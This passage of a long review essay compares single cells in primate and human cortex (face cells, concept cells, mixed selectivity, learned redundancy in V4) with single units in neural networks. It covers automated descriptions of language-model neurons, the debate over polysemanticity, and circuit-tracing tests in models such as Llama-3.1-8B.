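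These results support the recoding account, since a network that only had to describe faces compactly developed units resembling single cells. They also show that such a cell need not detect anything in the usual sense. In *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* (2017), Chang and Tsao report that they could construct faces that looked drastically different but produced identical responses in a single face cell. The cell measures a face's position along one axis and does not respond to differences along the others, so it can help to identify a person without representing that person. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026) describes similar behaviour in V4, where the responses of many cells vary gradually along an axis from the images that excite them least to those that excite them most. The channels in Passi and colleagues' network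 represented the same kind of contrast.

### Do brains and networks share axes?

In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether different brains and networks carry similar information along the same axes. They used several kinds of neural data and convolutional networks trained on natural images or sounds. They found consistent axes between individuals, between networks with different architectures and training goals, and between brains and networks that dealt with the same sense. If matches between single units and cells were accidents of particular experiments, the axes should have been rotated differently in each brain or network. Khosla and colleagues also report that these axes reduce the number of active neurons and the wiring needed to reach later stages, and improve generalisation under biologically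 realistic limits.

Some of these data come from voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a brain scanner measures. Each voxel contains a great many cells, so agreement between voxels is weaker evidence about single cells than the recordings from face patches are. Axes also tend to be shared but need not be. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reports that the choice of axes matters in trained networks but that no unique set is needed to reach the same accuracy. De Varda and colleagues found that the axes of language models matched one another only slightly better than random rotations did.

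Researchers have proposed different reasons for the agreement. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), hard tasks have so few minimal solutions that equal performance is enough to give systems the same axes. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different designs, tasks and training images. The dimensions that best matched human brain scans were those the networks shared, and reducing a network to fewer than ten of these hardly affected its similarity to the brain. This suggests that the agreement comes from features useful for many purposes rather than features specific to one task. However, a dimension can be a mixture of many units, so the finding concerns what networks represent rather than what single units do.

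Units in two systems can also fit the same label but respond differently. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain*, found units selective for faces, bodies or scenes in 36 trained image networks, but none that met their strict criterion in untrained ones. For each of 515 photographs, they then averaged the responses within each group of units and compared the averages with scans of the corresponding regions in eight people. After correction for noise, the typical correlation between two people was about 0.98 or higher in each region. Even the best network's correlation with people was 0.25 to 0.32 lower. The networks' face units responded more strongly to faces, as the human region does, but their responses put the individual photographs in a different order.

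Dipani and Ratan Murty also used regression to predict the brain responses from a weighted mix of the network's units. The category-selective units were neither necessary nor sufficient for accurate predictions. Removing them did not matter because the other units carried the same information. A network can therefore predict a face region well even if its own face units don't resemble that region.

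### Face cells and pictures of other things

Face cells are the standard example of feature detectors in the cortex, and researchers have studied them almost entirely with pictures of faces. *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific* (Vinken, Prince and colleagues, 2023) analysed responses to hundreds of other objects in and around macaque face patches. These responses were graded and predicted how strongly each cell preferred faces. If the cells only detected faces, their responses to other objects would be negligible or unrelated to faces. The responses to other objects also provided information about each cell's tuning that responses to faces did not. Colour and simple shape properties could not account for the relationship between a cell's responses to other objects and its preference for faces.

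One explanation is that a face cell measures a general visual property that faces happen to have in abundance. Describe each picture by a list of feature values **f**, taken for example from a late layer of an image network, and give the cell a list of weights **c**. The model is then

r = **c** · **f**

This is the same weighted mix, with **c** as the cell's preferred axis. The same axis applies to clocks, fruit and faces, and the cell responds most to faces because they lie furthest along it. Ponce, Livingstone, Kreiman and their co-authors (2022) note that face cells also respond partly to clocks, fruits and single eyes, and ask whether visual features related to faces might describe the cells better than the category does.

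People's judgements support the same conclusion. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* reports a test with pictures of objects in which people sometimes see a face. The researchers compared the least face-like of these pictures with the most face-like ordinary objects, so that both groups had an average face-likeness rating of about 3 out of 10. Face cells still responded slightly more to the illusory faces, so their responses did not simply reflect how much a picture looks like a face to people.

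In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) found that the general account is correct for only part of the response. They showed monkeys 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects while recording from two face patches. For each cell, they calculated one preferred axis from the responses to faces and another from the responses to objects. If the cell used a single general code, the two axes should match.

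Between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the axes were similar, and the object axes pointed towards faces. Within the next 20 milliseconds, the face axis changed, while the object axis stayed the same. In 62% of the cells in one patch, the face axis clearly reversed along the main dimensions that distinguish faces from other objects, and new preferences emerged for details that distinguish one face from another. A decoder trained to reconstruct faces from the early responses failed completely on the late ones, as did a decoder trained on the late responses and tested on the early ones.

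Averaging over the whole response would mix these two phases. Shi and colleagues interpret the early phase as detecting that a face is present and the later phase as identifying whose face it is. On this reading, the same cell acts as a detector for a few hundredths of a second and then supplies one coordinate of a description. A unit in an ordinary image network can't switch roles this way, because the picture passes through the layers once and each unit has one activation. The researchers think connections within each patch cause the switch, since it happened earlier in the patch closer to the eye, which rules out a signal sent back from the later patch.

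Even if the cells use a general code for faces and objects, that wouldn't show how the brain uses them. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which electrical stimulation of face patches distorted the appearance of faces but not of other objects. This suggests that later stages use activity in these patches as information about faces, although the cells also respond to clocks. But stimulating a patch affects many cells at once, so it can't establish the role of any one of them.

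### Concept cells and mixed selectivity

Some cells in the human brain are much more selective than face cells. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. They found cells that responded to very different pictures of one person or landmark and to little else they tested. One cell responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and also to her written name. Researchers now call these concept cells. Cao and colleagues (2025) describe such cells in the human amygdala and hippocampus as building blocks of memory for events.

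A name and a photograph have almost no visual features in common, so general visual properties can't explain the Halle Berry cell the way they might explain a face cell. But a test with a limited set of pictures can make a cell look more exclusive than it is. If someone knows 10,000 people and things, and a cell responds to 50 of them, then in a test with a random 100 the cell would respond to at least one about 39% of the time. In roughly three-quarters of those cases it would respond to exactly one, so a researcher would usually report a cell for a single concept even though it also responds to 49 others.

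Concept cells also fit Barlow's later version of recoding, in which few cells are active at once so that associations are easier to learn. The hippocampus is a plausible place for such a code because it is important for forming new memories. It is hard to tell from recordings in adults whether a cell's narrow response comes from a need to store events or from the statistics of experience.

In the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and following rules, many cells instead have mixed selectivity, meaning that they respond to combinations of variables. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings from monkeys that had to remember two pictures and their order. A cell might respond to a picture only if it came second and the monkey was doing one particular version of the task. Rigotti and colleagues could still work out a variable from the cells' combined activity after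 removing the cells' average preferences for it. The responses to combinations were weaker when the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests that the monkeys relied on them.

Asking what each of these cells detects would yield few useful answers, but together the cells carry the information the task requires. They are more like the task-specific recoders described in the first section than like concept cells.

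### Learning a rule

Mixed selectivity may partly reflect how much an animal has learned. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, recorded from macaques while they learned from scratch an exclusive-or rule, in which the answer is yes if exactly one of two conditions holds. The responses were high-dimensional and randomly mixed early in learning, then became low-dimensional and selective for the rule. When the monkeys applied the rule to new stimuli, the responses changed again, into a form that did not depend on the particular stimuli.

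The number of dimensions affects what a later cell can learn. Two conditions that can each be true or false give four combinations. If a population responds to these in four unrelated ways, a later cell that applies a threshold to a weighted sum of the responses can learn any of the 16 ways of assigning yes or no to the combinations. If the population responds only to the answer a rule gives, the later cell can learn only that rule, its reverse, or a constant yes or no. An animal that doesn't yet know the rule therefore benefits from random mixtures. Once it knows the rule, a simpler code prevents irrelevant details from interfering and makes the rule easier to apply to new stimuli.

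This is better evidence for the influence of a task than a match between a trained network and an adult brain would be, because the researchers observed the change as the animals learned. If the four combinations are equally common, only the task favours grouping them by this rule, not the statistics of the stimuli. However, the prefrontal cortex is many processing stages after the eye, and goals could shape its cells even if input statistics shape most cells in the visual areas.

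### Redundancy that grows with learning

In *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex*, Liu, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) recorded from V4 while training two monkeys on two tasks each. One task was to tell horizontal patterns from vertical ones, and the other was to tell the two diagonals apart. The patterns were noisy films that lasted 1.6 seconds, after which the monkey answered by looking towards one of two targets. Electrodes that stayed in place for weeks recorded an average of 34 signals per session in one monkey and 83 in the other, some from single cells and some from small groups.

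Liu and colleagues measured how well a weighted sum of the responses could distinguish the two orientations. They called the result for the actual responses I_real. Then they shuffled the trials separately for each cell, which keeps each cell's own responses but destroys the correlations between cells, and called the new result I_shuffle. Redundancy is the difference:

I_redundancy = I_shuffle − I_real

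A simplified case shows how it works. Suppose n cells prefer the same orientation. For each cell, let d be the difference between its average responses to the two orientations, divided by the standard deviation of its responses to one orientation. Let ρ be the correlation between the random variations of any two cells. Then, apart from a constant factor,

I_shuffle = nd²

I_real = nd² / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

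If the variations are independent, ρ is zero and so is the redundancy. With two cells and a correlation of 0.32, about 24% of the information is redundant. With 17 cells, a correlation of only 0.06 makes half of the information redundant, because the cells' errors no longer average out. Positive correlations between cells that prefer opposite orientations reduce redundancy, so the average correlation in a population does not reliably indicate its redundancy. In the recordings, the average correlation did not change consistently.

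Redundancy was close to zero when training began. As the monkeys improved, it rose in all four combinations of monkey and task, until about half of each cell's information was also present in the other recorded cells. Redundancy tended to be higher in sessions where a monkey did better, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.74.

The increase didn't come from a loss of information:

| Measure | Change as the monkeys learned |
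|---|---|
| I_shuffle, the sum of what the cells carry individually | Rose in all four cases |
| I_real, what the recorded cells carry together | Rose in three cases, with no clear change in the fourth |
| Redundancy | Rose in all four cases |

Single cells carried more information about the task, but much of the added information was the same across cells. Redundancy also grew within a trial, over the 1.6 seconds of the film in three of the four cases and within the first 450 milliseconds in the fourth.

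Liu and colleagues explain this with a theory called generative inference, in which sensory cells represent beliefs about the causes of an image. Each belief combines evidence from the eye with expectations from elsewhere in the brain. In these tasks, the orientation in one part of the film predicts the orientation everywhere else and at every later moment. Once the brain has learned this, a decision area can gather evidence from many cells and send its current conclusion back to all of them. Each cell then carries more information, and some of it is the same across all the cells.

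The result conflicts with the simple theory that sensory systems remove redundancy. The films introduced a new regularity, and a system that removes redundancy should have learned to cancel it. Many accounts of attention make a similar prediction, because they propose that attention suppresses the correlations that limit information. An independent study, *Changes in tuning curves, not neural population covariance, improve category separability* (2025), supports Liu and colleagues on this point. As a monkey learned new categories, changes in the tuning of single cells in V4 and the inferotemporal cortex made the categories easier to separate, but interactions between cells made them harder to separate than if the cells had responded independently.

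A defender of efficient coding could reply that the code arriving from the eye did not change. When the same monkeys passively viewed the films on the same days, redundancy did not rise consistently with learning. In the later stages of training, it was significantly higher during the task than during passive viewing in three of the four cases. Liu and colleagues conclude that the increase did not come from long-term changes in the feedforward pathway. Efficient coding could therefore still describe that pathway, while signals from other cells add the redundancy. But a defender who makes this reply gives up the claim that efficient coding explains what attention and learning do to cells in V4.

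The defender could also question the measure. Barlow's theory concerns all the information in natural inputs, but Liu and colleagues measured only information about a choice between two orientations. V4 cells respond to many other properties, and their responses to these, which the experiment didn't test, might have stayed as independent as before. The experiment also sampled a tiny fraction of V4, so it can't show whether the whole area gained or lost information about orientation.

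Perhaps the strongest reply is that redundancy can be efficient when the next stage doesn't receive input from every cell. Liu and colleagues simulated 256 cells and found that learning reduced the information in the whole population but increased it in small samples. The fewer cells a later area receives input from, the more it benefits from redundancy. The limited resource would then be connections to later cells instead of impulses or cells in V4. But a theory that allows any resource to be the limit can explain a rise in redundancy as easily as a fall. To make this reply testable, researchers would have to measure how many V4 cells send input to a later area and then predict how much redundancy learning should produce.

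## Audits that describe language-model units in words

Researchers can record every unit in a language model on as much text as they like, whereas physiologists can record from only a small sample of the cells in V4. But a language model has too many units for people to inspect one by one, so researchers have begun to use a second language model to describe in words what activates each unit, and to check how well the descriptions predict the unit's behaviour.

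The units, which most researchers call neurons, are in hidden layers throughout a transformer. Each unit reads the residual stream at one token, computes an activation a, and adds a × w back to the stream, where w is the unit's list of output weights. Training fixes w, so a trained unit always adds along the same line, and only the amount and sometimes the sign can change.

### Scoring a description

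Automated description usually has four steps:

1. Find passages that activate the unit strongly, and note its activation on each token.
2. Show these to a language model and ask for a short description of what activates the unit.
3. Give only the description to a language model, and have it predict the unit's activation on every token of some new passages.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predictions and the real activations.

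This test is demanding because a description can pick out the right kind of passage and still score low. For example, a unit that fires only on the word "John" might be described as responding to "religious names and terms". In a ten-word passage from a Gospel, the unit fires once, but a model using the description might predict activity on four words, including the right one. The correlation between predicted and actual activity would then be only 0.41.

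In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), OpenAI researchers applied the method to GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model with 307,200 units. The project interpreted 1.7% of them, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The descriptions of these roughly 5,200 units gave correlations above 0.7, enough to account for about half of the variation in a unit's activation.

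The other 98.3% were not necessarily polysemantic, because a low score can also mean that the describing model missed the pattern or that the predicting model misjudged the strength of the responses. A high score also does not prove that a unit has a single meaning. For example, if a unit fires equally for two unrelated patterns, each present on 1% of tokens and never together, a perfect description of only one pattern has a correlation of 0.70 with the unit's activation, right at the threshold. With three such patterns, the correlation is 0.57.

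Some newer methods therefore allow for several meanings. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, give a unit more than one description when one isn't enough. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, argue that a model can't describe such a unit adequately in a single pass, so they divide the work among several language-model agents. The number of descriptions depends on how finely a method divides the examples, so it isn't a count of the unit's meanings.

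It has also become practical to describe the units of whole models. In 2024 Choi and colleagues described the units of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has 14,336 such units in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in total.

### The cat-and-car unit

The belief that many units have several unrelated meanings rests partly on a few famous examples. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described one of them, unit 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image network that Google built in 2014. The unit responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

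In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, one of the paper's authors, changed his mind. Now at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, he argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, misread this evidence. He went back to the images he had seen hundreds of times, looked for what they had in common, and concluded that the unit responds to V shapes, such as a cat's face narrowing to a point or the front of a car seen at an angle.

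The V-shape description covers images that the older cats-and-cars description doesn't. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that pool-table corners and bullet-train noses also activate the unit, and that round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times adds that the unit doesn't fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. A unit for cats and cars wouldn't be expected to respond to pool tables, so these cases favour the V-shape description.

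They don't settle how much of the response the V shape explains. A test with simple shapes, like the one Pospisil and colleagues gave AlexNet's units, would show whether a bare V is enough to activate the unit. When Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October, he clarified that the unit still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the underlying feature they share. If a cat's face activates the unit much more than an equally sharp corner does, "V shape" is only part of the description. Later layers might also use the activation as evidence for cats and cars in particular, but a grid of images can't show whether they do.

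*Zoom In* contained a second influential example, in which a signal for cars appeared to spread into a set of dog units in a later layer. Cammarata and Olah interpreted this as superposition, which would let later units recover "car" from the combination of dog units. Cammarata now says that no later unit uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. That removes a piece of evidence that trained networks use superposition, but doesn't affect the toy models, which show only that networks can use it.

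### Recursive generalization

Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" to explain why units respond to such varied inputs if they don't combine patterns arbitrarily. On this account, a unit acquires new patterns during training by branching out from ones it already has. His example is a language-model unit that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only the finished unit could easily conclude that it mixes two unrelated things.

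Recursive generalization and superposition predict different groupings of patterns within a unit. Under superposition, patterns share a unit because they seldom occur together and so rarely interfere, whereas under recursive generalization they share it because each resembles, or means the same as, one the unit already detected. If recursive generalization is right, a unit should acquire its patterns one after another during training, each close to an existing one. Cammarata saw this happen when he retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the least readable units he could find.

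The two accounts also differ about what happens when units are scarce. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes, and reports that units in the smaller ones covered broader categories rather than combining unrelated things. One unit might respond to many kinds of car, where a larger network had a unit for each kind. In the main experiments of Elhage and colleagues, the toy networks could not merge features this way, because the features occurred independently of one another and so formed no natural categories.

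He attributes much of the remaining difficulty in interpreting units to poor architecture. Almost none of the units in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. He judges that 99–100% of them were after changes designed to help deep layers learn, with the same model size and training data. The last layer's closeness to the output may help, since units in trained image networks tend to be most selective for the classes there, but he describes the rest of the improved network as broadly interpretable too.

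One danger is that a determined observer can find a connection between almost any set of examples. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* illustrates Cammarata's idea with an invented unit that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, then explains that Italy produces them all. That connection could be a discovery, or just the sort a clever person would find for a random list.

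To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could show judges pairs of patterns, some from the same unit and some from different units, without revealing which were which. If the judges found good connections equally often in both kinds of pair, the connections would come from the judges' ingenuity.

In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes Cammarata's account of a unit that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses written in Base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. The addresses decoded to "pr" words, and the Bengali also led back to "pr" when translated. Anyone can repeat the decoding, so this explanation doesn't depend on ingenuity. These matches would be a strange coincidence if the unit were an arbitrary mixture.

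### What 1.7%, 70% and 90% measure

The essay's best-known numbers come from an audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a unit's activation. ReLU units never go below zero, but the SwiGLU units in many recent language models can. Their activation depends on two weighted sums, g (the gate) and u:

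activation = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

When g is 4, the activation is about 7.9 if u is 2 and about −7.9 if u is −2. When g is −4, the gate is nearly shut, and the activation stays close to zero for either value of u. A strongly positive activation adds w to the residual stream, while a strongly negative one subtracts it, and quite different text can trigger the two.

As thezvi points out, the 90% and the 1.7% from 2023 are not directly comparable, though many reports set them side by side, which makes the share of readable units seem to have risen about fiftyfold. An estimate for GPT-2 XL, the model that OpenAI studied in 2023, makes the differences easier to see. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, working with modern AI tools, now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 of the model's units have one main meaning.

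| Estimate | Model | What the researchers counted | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | Units | A description predicts activations with a correlation above 0.7 |
| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | Units | One main meaning |
| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Poles | One main job, often with related offshoots |

The increase from the first row to the second comes from better tools, a different standard, or both. The two rows concern the same network, and the sampling error with 500 units is only about four percentage points, so neither newer models nor chance can explain it. Scoring new descriptions of those 500 units by the 2023 method would show how much of the increase is due to the tools.

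The two standards also measure different things. A unit can have one meaning that no description predicts well, and a description such as "cats' faces and the fronts of cars" might predict a unit with two meanings very well. Counting poles instead of units also raises the figure. If 90% of poles have one main job and a unit's two poles are independent, both poles have one main job in only 81% of units, and in some of those units the two jobs will differ.

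### How much "one meaning" can cover

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but thought its definition of a single-meaning unit was too loose. Several of the examples still looked polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

Cammarata largely concedes that the number depends on the depth of the layer, on how closely related two jobs must be to count as one, and especially on how weak an activation must be before the auditor ignores it. A unit that responds strongly to the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Including the weak responses makes the unit look broader, though still coherent. When he looked more closely at only the strong activations, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures, but the samples were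 small. He thinks the more important question is why certain patterns share a unit.

The reply that most units group related things is reasonable, but it changes the original claim that most units have one meaning. That claim was about how narrow units are, and a unit that groups related things can be quite broad. Supporting the new claim requires a measure of relatedness, which a percentage of units with one main function doesn't provide.

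The boundaries between meanings also depend partly on language. The forum essay *polysemanticity is a misnomer*, whose author explored units in GPT-2 XL, describes an imaginary culture with separate concepts for a gate that people walk through and a gate for vehicles. Someone from that culture might think the English word "gate" has two meanings, although its uses share a recognisable core. The essay treats a unit's varied uses the same way. An English speaker might make the opposite mistake with a unit that follows a distinction English doesn't mark.

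Spelling causes a different problem. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, the source of the earlier example of river banks and savings banks, finds that shared word forms inflate measures of how much two concepts overlap in a network. In a hypothetical network, 100 units respond to sentences about savings banks and 100 to sentences about river banks, with 40 units in both sets. The overlap is 40 of the 160 units that respond to either, or 25%. If 30 of the shared units detect the word "bank" itself, rewriting the sentences with "lender" and "shore" removes those units from both sets. If each new word activates 30 units of its own, the overlap falls to 10 out of 190, or about 5%, which means that most of the original overlap came from the word "bank" rather than from the concepts.

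This confound supports Cammarata, because earlier researchers may have counted word detectors as polysemantic. But it also makes a high share of single-meaning units less impressive. Heap and colleagues showed with random networks that responses to single tokens are easy to describe even without training. An audit that counts every such response as a meaning could therefore find single-meaning units in an untrained network. A unit that groups "diy" with "do it yourself" is better evidence of learning, since the two share neither spelling nor tokens.

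An auditor's tools can also make a unit with one job appear to have two. Cammarata investigated the "unrelated jobs" of the *Titanic* unit and found that it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". His tool had missed this because it examined only the preceding text. Language models learn by predicting the next token, so the token about to appear can describe a unit better than the preceding text does.

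### Testing descriptions on a newer model

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November and studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides its units into groups called experts and uses only a few experts for each token.

The researchers first tested how much weak activations matter, since these are what make units look broad. When they set the weakest 92.2% to zero on every forward pass, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2, the probability it gives to the correct next token would fall by about 6% on average. Strong activations therefore account for most of the units' effect, and a description that covers only those still covers the main part of a unit's effect.

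They then grouped each unit's activity into "modes" according to which earlier components drove the unit and which later ones used its output, so they did not have to judge whether two pieces of text looked related. Most units had only one mode, or one that mattered overwhelmingly more than the rest. For example, a unit for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. But the paper acknowledges that "some neurons are genuinely polysemantic".

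Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the units and wrote descriptions, which the researchers tested in three ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Decide from the description whether a passage activates the unit, compared with random text | 95% accuracy |
| Remove the unit, then put back activations simulated from the description | Recovers 73% of the damage that could be restored, at high activations |
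| Write text intended to activate the unit | Stronger activation than anything in 10 billion tokens of text |

These results answer much of the worry about connections invented after the fact, because a description has to predict or produce something new, but they are less complete than they look. Suppose a unit fires in one passage in a thousand, and the judge is wrong about 5% of the passages that activate it and 5% of those that don't. Then only about 2% of the passages the judge picks out in ordinary text will activate the unit. Passages about Utah would also test a description such as "Colorado" more strictly than random text does.

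The third test, like every method that looks for a maximum, is limited because what activates a unit most strongly can be a poor guide to its other responses, as the monarch butterfly unit in AlexNet showed. Simulation is the most informative of the three tests, because the description has to give the right activation strength on each token and the rest of the model has to be able to use the result. But it covers only high activations, where a unit is easiest to describe.

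### Larger models, more active units

Tigges and colleagues took their sparsity figure from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. The study let each model's loss rise by at most 2.9% and measured how many units the model had to keep on each token.

In all four families of dense models, which use every unit for every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their units. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. It was only 7.8% in the mixture-of-experts model, where Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 units in the chosen experts and left intact another expert that is always on. The number of units needed per token still rose with model size, because larger models have so many more units. The largest Gemma 3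 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest.

A larger model may therefore have units that are easier to describe one at a time, as Cammarata suggests, while a complete account of how it processes one word gets longer. Hindustan Times reports that Nanda also objects on grounds of completeness. He accepts that researchers may make sense of some of what a unit does, but thinks it will be hard to guarantee that they have found everything. A unit for pointed objects could be harmless alone but form part of a dangerous plan when it fires with a unit for socks. Critics have also argued that understanding a model means explaining how its units connect into circuits.

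Cammarata expects researchers to study units and circuits together, and doesn't claim that descriptions of single units are enough. He thinks each explanation will narrow down the others as researchers explain more of the network. The audits so far don't test these predictions.

The choice of text also limits the audits. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the work of Tigges and colleagues but notes that one purpose of such research is to predict how models behave in situations unlike their training data. A unit's description comes from the text that researchers ran through the model, and a rare second meaning could be absent from even a very large body of text. Similarly, a cell that responds to 50 people may seem to respond to only one in a short test.

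### What a unit adds to the output

All the percentages so far depend mainly on what activates a unit. Units can also be judged by what they contribute, because each unit always adds a multiple of the same list w. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a unit in the 28th layer of Llama-3.1-8B that is active both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the unit makes the word "John" more likely. Judged by its inputs alone, it would look like a clear case of a unit with two unrelated meanings.

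The automated description from the 2024 database doesn't include "John". It was written to describe when the unit activates, so it could be accurate without describing the unit's function. Sejnowski and Lehky raised the same problem about cells in the visual cortex. For the language-model unit, researchers can work out its function from the weights.

Shone and Dunlap found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A unit whose output weights combined two unrelated concepts should add both whenever it fires, so this low rate is evidence against arbitrary mixing on the output side. It doesn't show that the units are narrow on the input side, and it can't be compared with Cammarata's 90% because it is a percentage of cases rather than units.

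The "John" unit might detect situations where "John" is the right answer, or it might only help to produce the word, as the tree units in Bau and colleagues' image generator help to draw trees. In either case, it doesn't detect Gospels or password crackers.

### Detectors that generalize

If Cammarata is right, a typical unit is both a detector and a generalizer. These roles are compatible because every useful detector has to respond alike to different inputs. A unit for dogs' snouts responds alike to different breeds, and the V-shape unit responds alike to a fox and a bullet train. Whether a unit is better described as a detector or a recoder depends on whether later layers also treat the grouped patterns alike. If "diy" and "do it yourself" lead the model towards the same next words through this unit, it detects one feature with two spellings. If later layers always need other units to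 tell the two apart before they can use the signal, the unit supplies one coordinate of a description, as a recoder does.

The essay doesn't support the idea that units are mostly arbitrary mixtures, but it also doesn't show that the trained task shaped them. In an image classifier, one can change the labels and keep the pictures, but a language model's basic task is to predict the next token in its input text, so its target outputs come from the same text as its inputs. A unit that groups phrases because similar words follow them serves the task and also reflects the statistics of the input. Even accurate descriptions of such units can't separate the task's influence from that of the input statistics.

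Cammarata has moved away from thinking of units as detectors. In a passage that Hyperdimensional quotes, he writes, "Now I think of them more as control flow." On this view, a unit often lets information into one region of the network or keeps it out. This resembles Barlow's suggestion that sensory relays might be control points. Such a unit could have a readable description without serving as evidence for the pattern described. To test whether a unit works this way, researchers would have to change its activation and see which later units stop responding to their own inputs.

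## Circuit tests on the units of language models

Researchers look for circuits to find out what the rest of a language model does with a unit's output. A circuit is a small part of a network that carries out one behaviour, such as choosing between "is" and "are". Its parts can be large components or, in most of the work below, single units.

### Finding a circuit and testing it

A model such as Llama-3.1-8B has too many units for researchers to remove them one at a time for every prompt. They instead estimate all the effects at once:

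score = activation × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which a measure of the output, such as the log probability of the predicted token, changes with the unit's activation. If the activation is 3 and the gradient is 0.2, setting the unit to zero should lower the log probability by about 0.6, which nearly halves the probability. One forward pass and one backward pass through the model give the scores of all the units.

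The score assumes that the output changes linearly as the activation falls to zero, which often isn't true. Duplicate units, for instance, can both score close to zero. Researchers therefore use the scores only to choose candidates, then test the highest-scoring units by ablation. Removing these units should break the behaviour, and removing everything else should preserve it.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measure the two results as follows. Let m(C) be how strongly the model prefers the correct word when only the units in C work normally and all the others stay at their average activations. Then

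faithfulness = [m(C) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

completeness = [m(all except C) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose the intact model's preference is 4 and it falls to 0 when no unit works normally. If the circuit alone gives 3.6 and the model without it gives 0.4, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9 and its completeness is 0.1.

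### Subject–verb agreement

Arora and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb has to agree with the first noun. For each of four sentence types, they scored units on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural, then tested the resulting circuit on 40 new pairs. About 100 units were enough to control the verb, and with about 200 both scores were nearly perfect. Circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features were no smaller when they performed equally well.

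Earlier comparisons had favoured sparse autoencoders, and Arora and colleagues closed the gap with two changes. The first was to build circuits from the activations of individual units. Earlier work had often used the entries of a layer's output, which is the list of numbers that all its units together add to the residual stream. Each entry mixes contributions from thousands of units, and no function *f* acts on it separately. Switching to activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

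Arora and colleagues' second change was to score units with relevance patching (RelP) instead of the usual method, Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over several steps as a unit's activation moves from its value for one sentence to its value for the paired sentence. It needs a backward pass for each step and can be noisy in deep models. RelP computes a single gradient through a simplified copy of the model, with most of the nonlinear parts frozen at their current values. In this copy a gated unit still multiplies two weighted sums, so doubling its input quadruples its output. Activation × gradient would therefore count the unit's contribution twice, so RelP halves the gradient there. The ablation tests use the original model.

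The circuit sizes include a unit once for every token at which it matters, so a circuit with 200 entries can have fewer than 200 distinct units. For example, one unit that responds to plural subjects appeared at three token positions in the same circuit.

The method also works for questions that need an intermediate step. For "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Arora and colleagues traced a circuit of 257 units in a chat-trained version of the model. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group made it name the capitals of other states. Changing just one unit in the "say a capital" group could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. But the researchers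 chose the 23 units by hand, and these units make up less than a tenth of the circuit.

The same team found a unit whose influence in addition problems was closely tied to whether the answer ended in 7. The unit's automated description mentions years such as 2017 and 1797 in texts about US presidents but, as with the "John" unit, leaves out this role in addition.

### Units that add

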